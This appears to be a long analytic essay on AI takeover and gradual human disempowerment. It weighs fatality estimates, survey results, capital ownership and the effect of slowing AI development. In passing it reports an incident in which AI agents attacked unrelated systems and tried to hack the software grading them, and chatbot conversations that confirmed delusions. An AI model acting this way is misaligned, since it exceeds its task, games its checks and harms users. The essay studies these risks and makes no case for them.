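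Ryan Greenblatt estimates the death toll of an AI takeover in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. If misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, he thinks there is about a 25% chance that humans go extinct within 300 years, and he expects about 50% of the people alive at the time of the takeover to die. The 50% is an average over takeovers that range from killing hardly anyone to killing everyone.

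The largest danger is industrial growth. AI systems that did not care about people would probably kill them as a by-product, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart for materials. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the reachable universe shrinks slowly, AI systems delayed by a year would lose only about a fifth of a billionth of what they could ever reach.

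People would not choose to be saved in the ways that use the fewest resources. Greenblatt thinks AI systems could preserve the whole Earth with less than a billionth of their resources. They could use even less by moving everyone into shelters and then wrecking the planet. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth.

AI systems might use the resources needed to keep people alive because they care about people at least slightly, or because someone else rewards them for it. The reward could come from aliens they one day meet who want living humans, or through acausal trade, in which civilisations that never make contact each do what they predict the other would reward. Greenblatt thinks trade matters more than caring, so much of this optimism about survival depends on guesses about beings nobody has observed.

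Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AI systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive is not enough. AI systems might be too impatient to accept any delay, might be racing each other and unable to agree on a pause, or might never act on the motive, as people often fail to act on trivial priorities. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for AI systems with stronger motives and for those that don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people at 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

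AI systems that want to kill people, or to remake them against their will, add about four percentage points to the chance of extinction. The struggle for power adds about five. Industrial growth kills a quarter of people on average even when it doesn't cause extinction. Altogether, the chance of extinction after an AI takeover is roughly 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, about 35% of people die, so the expected death toll is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51% of people.

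Greenblatt's definition of death affects the comparison with comfortable disempowerment. If an AI system rewired everyone's brain so that they approved of it, Greenblatt would count them as dead. The survivors therefore exclude people in the most extreme versions of the shaped-preferences case, but include people in shelters on a ruined planet, who may not be comfortable.

### Whether slight caring would be enough

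One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AI systems would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader thought that engineers who could make AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover. Replacing Greenblatt's estimate of 85% with 15% lowers the chance that a small motive saves people from 68% to 12%.

Another critic objected that caring slightly about people does not mean giving them a small share of resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1% of it on apples. Even a billionth of the universe contains whole galaxies, and an AI system might have better uses for them.

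If there are 4 billion reachable galaxies with 100 billion stars each, a year's delay puts about 80 billion stars out of reach. An AI system that values each human life as much as a thousandth of a star would value all eight billion people as much as eight million stars, so it should accept a delay of about 50 minutes to save them. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person at nearly a whole star.

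Greenblatt replied that the relevant kind of caring is a willingness to give up a small fraction of what one has, however much that fraction amounts to. Most people, including those who generally want to do as much good as possible, would not kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy. The critic agreed that humans often care this way, but thought it a poor description of AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. Survival therefore depends on how AI systems weigh people against everything else they want, and we can't infer that from how few resources saving people would take.

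### A more sharply divided estimate

The researcher John Clark Levin thinks AI will probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Levin gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of the population, a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, and an 8% chance of anything in between. These figures include futures in which AI doesn't take over. If it does, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

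Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. Faced with boiling oceans, they would either defeat the AI system or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to work until they fail completely. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic, but once they are overwhelmed, deaths can rise more than tenfold. Levin also compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill half the passengers but no more. Finally, Levin doubts that AI systems would calmly weigh lives against galaxies. When today's systems defy people, they have usually slipped into an irrational or malicious persona.

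The airliner comparison is a good reason to expect few takeovers to kill about half of humanity, but it isn't evidence about whether deadly takeovers outnumber nearly harmless ones. We would get Levin's 89% if half of people died in the intermediate futures and every takeover killed at least 1% of the population: (0.29 + 0.04) ÷ 0.37 = 0.89. If Levin calculated it this way, the figure leaves out the takeovers that would matter most here, those in which nearly everyone lives.

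Greenblatt thinks such takeovers are plausible. Human coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's people, and an AI system steadily gaining power may not benefit from a massacre that would provoke a response. Critics answer that AI systems, unlike coup leaders, might not want people to rule over.

### If nobody seizes power

These estimates do not apply directly to gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems would gain much of their power through ordinary business. Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power that AI systems gain through payment or trade with people, as long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deal.

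Some dangers would be smaller. There might be no struggle for power, which Greenblatt estimates kills a quarter of people on average even when industrial growth does not wipe them out. Many AI systems would still do what their owners asked, and courts, pension funds and health services would still be running when machines took over most of the work.

But Greenblatt's small motive would be more likely to fail under gradual disempowerment. It can fail when AI systems are racing each other and cannot agree to spare people, and that kind of competition drives gradual disempowerment. If competition made the motive fail 60% of the time instead of 20%, the chance that such a motive exists and works would drop from 68% to 34%. Gradual loss could therefore be safer or more dangerous than a takeover, depending on whether people lose more from a violent struggle or from unstoppable competition.

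### Whether comfort would last

How long the comfort has to last depends on who needs it. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of ending each year. Someone with 40 years to live then has a 96% chance of staying comfortable throughout, compared with 67% for someone with 400 years to live and almost zero for a society that hopes to last 10,000 years. Nesov's argument implies that the yearly risk falls towards zero once AI systems are secure and their values are stable.

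The argument for absolute disempowerment, in which people lose even the basics, implies that the risk grows as the machine economy expands and makes land and energy more valuable. A family that has to keep outbidding machines for an acre will eventually lose it unless their income grows as fast as the price, but the rising price does them no harm if the law reserves the acre for them.

Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people are unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long. He expects that even if AI systems obey their users perfectly, competition will push everyone, from shopkeepers to governments, to let the AI work without interference. He thinks most people would eventually no longer produce enough to justify the food and energy that keep them alive.

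The loss of control and the deaths could be years apart. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as davidad, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control could be one to five years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. Under that forecast, people who were comfortable after losing control would not stay so for long. This would affect people who expected to die of old age within the decade far less than it would affect their grandchildren.

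The economist Tyler Cowen is more optimistic. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he points out that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society acting together, yet societies rarely gang up on individuals. He thinks AI systems in China and America are also unlikely to collude, so he expects them to keep each other in check.

Mowshowitz answers that people could lose everything even if AI systems don't collude. Checks and balances among humans don't protect monkeys, which depend on people who are willing and able to keep them alive. If AI systems compete, none of them may be able to protect us.

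The comparison with monkeys also shows that people's survival and comfort would depend on limiting competition between AI systems. If competition forced every system to spend all its resources on growth, any that spent some on people would lose to those that didn't. But if the systems could make binding agreements, or a government could enforce a common rule, they could all give up a billionth of their resources without any falling behind. Mowshowitz sees some hope in solving alignment first and then asking a well-aligned AI how to avoid disempowerment, provided nobody has already taken irreversible steps.

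### Whether owning the machines would help

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares people who hope to stay rich and influential by owning the machine economy to the landowning aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats then owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed enormous investment, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players at best.

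Millidge's explanation begins with land, which had been the main source of wealth before factories and railways became far more profitable. Owners could try to keep up by buying a small part of everything, but the fastest growth usually comes from new firms that outsiders cannot easily invest in. Even today, an ordinary investor cannot buy a share of every start-up.

Owners also fail to capture all the value their capital creates. That would require charging each borrower or tenant the most they could pay. Medieval landlords came close, because harvests were predictable and every farmer needed land. But a landlord who knew only farming could not tell what a factory on the same land would earn, so the factory owner kept much of the profit. Independent AI systems could build up savings in the same way and reinvest them.

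Even if people keep 99% of their share of the economy in each round of growth, their share falls below 1% after about 460 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value. If people's share halved in each round, it would reach about a billionth, the level of the small-share case, after 30 rounds.

A falling share of wealth does not necessarily make people poorer. If the economy doubled in each round and people kept 99% of their share, their wealth would grow by a factor of 1.98 per round. If they kept half, their wealth would stay the same, and they would become worse off if land and energy became more expensive. Comfort therefore depends on growth outpacing both the loss of share and the rise in prices, but people could lose influence either way.

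People might lose influence even before their share fell. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and an investor with money in thousands of companies has little reason to study any one of them. AI managers would be faster and better informed than today's executives, so people might legally own a company but have almost no say in it.

Millidge thinks people will probably live much better than now for decades or even centuries, partly because their political power will outlast their economic power and welfare states will share out some of the wealth. Whether people survive in the long run depends on how fiercely AI systems compete and whether those systems need the same resources as people.

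In the LessWrong discussion of Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one commenter noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this ignores families that lost everything, such as the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty. Aristocratic history supports Millidge's claim that owners can lose power, but it is poor evidence about whether they stay comfortable, because some families stayed rich while others lost their land or their lives.

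A stronger reply is that if people could build AI systems that were both competitive and completely loyal, those systems would invest and manage on their behalf, with no conflict of interest and no gap in knowledge. People could then keep most of their capital even if other AI systems were independent. This would remove two of Millidge's main reasons, but it assumes that researchers have solved alignment without making AI systems less competitive.

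Trammell suggests in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI could make fortunes last longer than ever. Wars, revolutions and careless heirs have repeatedly broken up old fortunes, but in a more stable world, owners could control how their descendants use an inheritance even after death, or might never die. That would protect people who were already rich, but Trammell thinks inequality would become extreme without a global, highly progressive tax on capital.

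People without capital would depend on taxes or charity, though the cost of supporting them could be small. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers a world in which only Americans grow rich from AI and their government gives nothing to foreigners. If American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, 1% of it would give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That would take eight years if the economy doubled every six months. The calculation measures wealth by what it can buy to meet human needs, so it would take longer if land and energy prices rose.

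All these arguments assume that property rights survive. Another commenter on Millidge's essay asked why very powerful AIs would keep a system that recognises human property but gives AIs none. Owning capital can keep people out of poverty only while something else, such as law, loyalty or goodwill, protects their ownership.

### What expert surveys ask

Most surveys that cover the chance of people losing their influence combine it with extinction in a single question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Among the 1,321 who answered a question about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The heading of the section that reports these answers mentions only extinction, so it is easy to mistake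 the 5% for the chance that everyone dies.

Two researchers who expect the same future could also give very different answers because they read the question differently. Comfortable disempowerment is permanent, but someone who expects people to live well may not think it "similarly" severe to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids this ambiguity by treating the disempowerment of surviving humans as a separate outcome from extinction, although both involve a permanent loss of influence.

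More recent surveys have kept the combined wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a talk about AI risk at Harvard University gave a median answer of between 40% and 60% beforehand. They had chosen to attend, and the organisers had altered the question slightly, so the difference from 2023 does not show that experts have changed their minds.

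In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another said they would not count a future as disempowerment if what people would want after careful reflection still had a major influence on it.

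A combined figure for extinction and disempowerment omits the probability of each, which a self-interested evaluator most needs to know. Suppose two experts both answer 25%. One means a 24% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of comfortable disempowerment, and the other means a 1% chance of extinction and a 24% chance of comfortable disempowerment. For someone who values comfortable disempowerment at 0.8, the first forecast implies an expected loss of 0.24 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.242. The second implies 0.01 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.058, about a quarter as much. An impartial evaluator who thinks AI systems would create nothing of value would see almost no difference between the two forecasts.

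Other surveys leave out comfortable disempowerment. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's estimate for the period to 2100 was between 2% and 10%, depending on how fast AI progresses. A future in which everybody lost all influence but nobody died would not count as such a catastrophe. The panel also forecast how many of the largest economies would become authoritarian, which is relevant to political influence but doesn't show whether humans or machines would hold power.

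*Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) describes a study of 272 experts that defined catastrophe more broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation. Disempowerment might count as intangible harm, but the answers do not show how many experts had it in mind. The study also covered only the next five years, according to MIT Sloan, and a gradual loss of influence could take much longer.

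Even asking about a particular danger can affect the result. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. When asked an open question about what worried them, the researchers gave answers very different from the headlines about human extinction. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% when asked for a number may still not mention it when asked about their worries.

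### Questions that separate death from lost control

The Forecasting Research Institute asked more relevant questions in 2023, when it brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records. The concerned group gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Comfortable disempowerment would not count as a collapse, which required either a tiny world economy or a population below one million for at least a million years.

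The forecasters also said when, if ever, they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Separately, the concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, the death of half the population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. So even many sceptics expected people to lose their leading role eventually, but most did not think mass death or misery was the likely result. However, the forecasters were not asked whether the loss would be permanent, and AI systems could be the main force in the world while still following human wishes.

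The same year, Christiano estimated the risk of mass death separately from the risk of a ruined future. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* charts his estimates. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI's arrival. Of that 20%, 11 points came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in the same ten years, which included another 15 points for mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia.

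Subtracting the deaths from the ruined futures leaves a 26% chance that the future is ruined but most people are still alive after ten years. That 26% includes comfortable disempowerment, but also miserable dictatorships, takeovers that kill 40% of people, and futures in which most people die in the eleventh year. It is therefore an upper limit on Christiano's probability for a comfortable but ruined future in that period. He warned that his numbers changed from day to day and were precise to about half a significant figure.

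One reader objected that some futures are neither good nor irreversibly ruined. For example, people might spend a thousand years under an immortal dictator and then recover. A good survey would therefore ask separately whether people lose their influence, whether they can get it back, how many die, and how the survivors live.

### Multiplying the three chances

No survey gives all three numbers, so an evaluator has to choose them. Estimates of the chance of losing influence vary widely. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that people use AI to bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near future. Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100. These figures include extinction, but an estimate for comfortable disempowerment should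 also include losses that come after 2100 or that respondents did not think severe enough to count.

The table shows illustrative numbers for four views. The second column covers permanent loss, including cases where people die. Survival means an individual's chance of surviving, and comfort counts only if it lasts for the rest of their life.

| View | Influence lost | Person survives the loss | Comfort lasts | Comfortable disempowerment |
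|---|---|---|---|---|
| People probably keep control | 10% | 80% | 80% | 6% |
| Middle estimate | 40% | 60% | 60% | 14% |
| Keeping people is cheap, as Nesov argues | 80% | 85% | 90% | 61% |
| Competition leaves nothing for people, as Mowshowitz fears | 80% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

The middle estimate of survival is slightly above the 50% that Greenblatt expects after a takeover, because people who lose power gradually might avoid the violence of a takeover. The 60% estimate for lasting comfort has the least evidence behind it, since it depends on how AI systems that do not yet exist will compete and cooperate.

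The estimated chance of comfortable disempowerment ranges from 5% to 61%, and a low estimate can reflect optimism or pessimism. Someone who thinks people will probably keep control puts it at 6% because they see a 90% chance that people never lose their influence. Someone who fears fierce competition puts it at 5% because they see a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that people lose their influence and die.

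These chances also affect how to value a loss of influence. The self-interested woman from earlier valued the small-share case at 0.8, assuming her comfort was certain. Suppose she values surviving without comfort at 0.3. At the middle estimates, losing influence gives her a 36% chance of comfort, a 24% chance of hardship and a 40% chance of death, for a value of 0.36 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.36. To avoid that, she should accept a gamble between flourishing and death with a 36% chance of flourishing. She would have insisted on 80% if her comfort had been guaranteed. The chance she should insist on rises to 64% if Nesov is right about the resources needed to keep people, and falls to 9% if Mowshowitz is right about competition.

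## Whether faster AI development makes it more likely

Faster AI development could make comfortable disempowerment either more or less likely. It probably makes people more likely to lose their influence, because they have less time to protect it, but it probably makes them less likely to survive the loss. The middle estimates are a 40% chance that people lose their influence, a 60% chance that they survive the loss and a 60% chance that comfort lasts, which multiply to 14%. If faster development raised the chance of losing influence to 60% and changed nothing else, the total would be 22%. If it also cut the chance of survival to 35%, the total would be 13%.

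### Three speeds

AI development has at least three speeds: how quickly AI systems get better at tasks (capability growth), how quickly people put them to use (deployment), and how quickly people give them the authority to decide (handover). A hospital might gain access in 2027 to a system that plans cancer treatment better than its doctors, start using it for second opinions in 2030, and let it choose treatments without a doctor's approval in 2040. Doctors and patients would lose influence mainly in 2040, and the loss would be permanent only if the hospital could no longer reverse that decision.

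A policy that slows the growth of AI capabilities doesn't necessarily slow the handover of decisions to AI by the same amount. A country with rapidly improving AI could still hand over decisions slowly if its laws required officials to make certain decisions themselves. And if AI stopped improving tomorrow, organisations could still spend decades finding more decisions to leave to the systems they already had.

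Inside AI companies, the three speeds are harder to separate. A company can use a new model as soon as training ends, and each research decision staff leave to the model may help them build the next one sooner.

### How fast capabilities are growing

The most detailed measurement from inside a company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including computing power, staffing and results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively guessed that AI's own help with the research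 accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

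Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for overall progress to double, researchers have to work much more than twice as fast. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra puts today's figure at perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

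Outsiders could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration. Even Anthropic may have recognised the change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. A government that waited for public evidence would act even later.

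METR measured capability growth at one company. Its figures don't show how quickly hospitals or ministries are deploying AI, or how much authority they are giving it.

### How speed could cost people their influence

Laws take years to write. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to outpace regulators in the same way across the whole economy. If capabilities grow twice as fast as before, a law that takes four years to write arrives after eight years' worth of progress at the old pace.

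People also have to secure protections while they still have the power to demand them. Workers can strike for a share of AI profits or a legal right to overrule machines only while their employers need them. If AI took 28 years to take over most work, Americans would have seven presidential elections in which to secure their property and political rights, but only one if it took four years.

Faster improvement also puts cautious firms at a greater disadvantage. Suppose two firms use AI to manage their supplies. One adopts every new system immediately, and the other spends two years checking each one. If the systems improve by 10% a year, the hasty firm's system is always 21% better than the careful firm's. If they improve by 50% a year, it is 125% better. A careful firm that could survive at the slower pace might go bankrupt at the faster one, and its managers would know this before they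 decided how much to delegate to AI.

Speed could also affect people's share of resources. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in AI could claim unowned resources in the solar system and turn that lead into permanent dominance. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. If machines start building in space before governments agree on who owns what, people could end up in the small-share case simply because nobody had reserved more for them.

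### Why slower development might not help

People could also lose their influence slowly, if institutions stop needing them over 50 years rather than five. A slow loss might even be harder to reverse. If a ministry hands its work to AI over five years, most of its senior officials will still remember how to do it, but if the change takes 40 years, nearly all of them will have retired.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* simulates how long safeguards would delay disempowerment. In its model, governments lose the experts who could challenge AI systems, and those systems go on pursuing values that people have outgrown. Without safeguards, people's ability to contest decisions falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. With a formal way to challenge decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for important but neglected problems,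 this still happens, but it takes 25 to 35 years.

Those dates depend on assumptions that have not been tested, since no government has yet handed most of its decisions to advanced AI. One assumption is that institutions cannot realistically recover once their abilities fall below a certain threshold. If they could retrain their staff, the extra decade might be enough to prevent a permanent loss.

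*Why do we need social singularity?* raises a different objection to gradual scenarios, which is that they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as people organising against it. People also act on what they expect. Customers who wrongly believe their bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to replace them might likewise demand bans long before it could.

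If that is right, rapid change could provoke resistance that slow change would not, but it could also leave opponents too little time to organise. The paper supports its case with historical comparisons, including the development of modern weapons. We can see from these that people shape what happens to a technology, but not how strong resistance to AI would be or whether it would come in time.

Very fast progress could also turn gradual disempowerment into an AI takeover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), fears that AI systems that build their own successors could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. He cites an incident involving OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the software that graded its work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within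 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the entire internet. If a later swarm seized power and killed most people, comfortable disempowerment would become less likely, but only because a worse outcome had replaced it.

A badly run slowdown could do harm too. A country can slow down most easily when it is far ahead, because nobody will overtake it. But Forethought points out that plans with a single leader or a single international project could give one organisation extreme power and make autocracy more likely. Most people would then have as little influence as they would under AI rule. Forethought prefers a lead shared by several companies or a group of democracies, or a project that includes the whole world. Bostrom also warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

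### What people already hand over

Ordinary chatbot use provides some evidence about how readily people let AI decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on their values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

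Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied made-up information, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three kinds of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me".

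The researchers classified another 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025 to see whether this was changing. Worrying patterns became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released the more capable Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Better models may lead people to hand over more to them. But the researchers thought a new release could not fully explain the increase, because it built up over several months. More vulnerable people might have started leaving ratings, or users might have grown more comfortable discussing their problems.

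Users also gave a thumbs-up to these conversations more often than to conversations in general. People may therefore hand over their judgement because they like the result, even when no competitor is forcing them to. Slower AI development would delay that kind of handover without removing the reason for it. However, users gave below-average ratings when they had already acted on Claude's words in ways that conflicted with their values, so they seem to object once they notice the harm.

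These figures don't measure humanity's influence. Someone who lets Claude write their love letters can still vote, and Claude can replace workers who have never used it. The researchers point out that losing a skill isn't always disempowering. People who rely on GPS may be unable to navigate by the stars, but they still choose where to go. The study also covered only one company's chatbot and looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't show whether a person who began by asking for advice later stopped deciding for themselves.

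### How a delay could make it likelier and still be worthwhile

Slower development could still be a good idea even if it made comfortable disempowerment more likely. People can use a delay to make AI systems safer, and some of that work would save lives without preserving anyone's influence. For example, researchers might make AI systems care about people enough to spare them but not enough to obey them. Other work would turn comfortable disempowerment into flourishing, such as making AI systems reliably follow the decisions of elected governments. A delay makes comfortable disempowerment more likely if the probability this outcome gains from extinction is greater than the probability it loses to flourishing.

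The table gives invented probabilities for two people who disagree about the main danger. Both expect the same kinds of safety work during a delay. For simplicity, the table leaves out other outcomes.

| Main danger | Pace | Flourishing | Comfortable disempowerment | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Fast | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Extinction | Slow | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Lost influence | Fast | 30% | 60% | 10% |
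| Lost influence | Slow | 55% | 40% | 5% |

For the person who mainly fears extinction, the delay moves 25 percentage points of probability from extinction to comfortable disempowerment and 10 from there to flourishing, so comfortable disempowerment rises from 20% to 35%. For the person who mainly fears losing influence, the delay moves only 5 points from extinction to comfortable disempowerment but 25 from there to flourishing, so comfortable disempowerment falls from 60% to 40%.

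Both should welcome the delay. If they value comfortable disempowerment at 0.8, as the self-interested woman did, the prospect improves from 0.36 to 0.58 for the one who fears extinction and from 0.78 to 0.87 for the other. An impartial evaluator who thinks AI systems would create nothing of value would also see an improvement, but nearly all of it would come from the extra flourishing. These figures leave out people who would die of other causes during the delay.

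A delay can produce the same rise in comfortable disempowerment even if nobody does any useful safety work and people only grow more dependent on AI. If we start again from the fast figures of the person who fears extinction, such a delay might move 10 percentage points from flourishing to comfortable disempowerment and leave extinction at 60%. Comfortable disempowerment would rise to 30%, but the self-interested value of the whole prospect would fall from 0.36 to 0.34. To judge a delay, we need to know which outcomes it made less likely.

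### Proposals for slowing down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, and the total later rose to 1,171. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to do so immediately.

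Amodei went further in September and called for companies to slow down. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from the weaker models of that time. Now that they have more capable models, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He adds that the public would have more time to debate how society should use AI.

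In November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let governments limit the pace of development. For example, governments could require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the essay also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

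A wait of 60 to 90 days could give evaluators time to test a model, but it would be too short for a parliament to decide what happens to people whose work the model replaces. Even four such waits would add less than a year, whereas the AI Act took more than three years. Amodei's proposals would therefore do more to prevent a takeover than a gradual loss of influence. If they succeeded, they could make comfortable disempowerment more likely, as the delay did for the person who mainly feared extinction.

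The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the speed of capability growth matters most. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from adoption, and expect AI's effects on society to take decades because people and organisations change slowly. AI may also improve more slowly at open-ended tasks, such as running a ministry, than at tasks with checkable answers. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't rule this out. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient.

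If they are right, slowing capability growth by a year might hardly change when a court hands decisions to AI, because the court's budget, staff and rules would have delayed it anyway. People would also have longer to prepare than METR's figures suggest. But slow adoption protects people only partially. A ministry that takes 20 years to adopt AI can still hand everything over to it eventually, and a firm that adapts slowly may lose its customers to a new one that AI has run from the start.

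Governments could also slow deployment and handover directly. Forethought suggests requiring people to supervise robots' work, and writing expiry dates into major new laws so that each generation has to decide whether to renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes requiring people to deliberate over the most important government decisions, even when AI would decide faster, because they will lose the ability if they don't use it.

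Such rules cost money, and a country that adopted them alone could fall behind its rivals. Forethought is still fairly hopeful that America and China could agree on some limits. Leaders in both countries have reason to avoid an economy that doubles every six months, because it would threaten their hold on power. Each country could limit how many power stations it builds in a year and check whether the other does the same. It would be much harder to check whether a company was secretly improving its software.

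### What would show which effect is larger

Researchers could compare organisations, such as hospitals, that rely equally heavily on AI but came to do so at different speeds. If haste is the main problem, hospitals that took two years should have weaker safeguards than hospitals that took ten, such as fewer doctors with the authority to overrule the system. If slow drift is the main problem, the hospitals that took ten years should do worse, because more of their doctors would have forgotten how to work without AI. Researchers could test this by giving doctors old cases to treat without it. Well-run hospitals might adopt AI faster and also keep better safeguards, so the comparison would be more convincing if a health service chose at random which hospitals adopted it quickly.

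Organisations could test whether capability growth drives handover by recording how often people overrule AI systems and whether those decisions stand. If overruling drops within months of each stronger model's release, slower capability growth would probably give people more time. If it drops only when organisations change their staff or rules, regardless of which models are available, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better explanation, and slowing capability growth would achieve less. Chatbot companies could run a similar test by following the same consenting users through several releases, which would avoid the changing mix of users that made the trend in *Who's in Charge?* hard to interpret.

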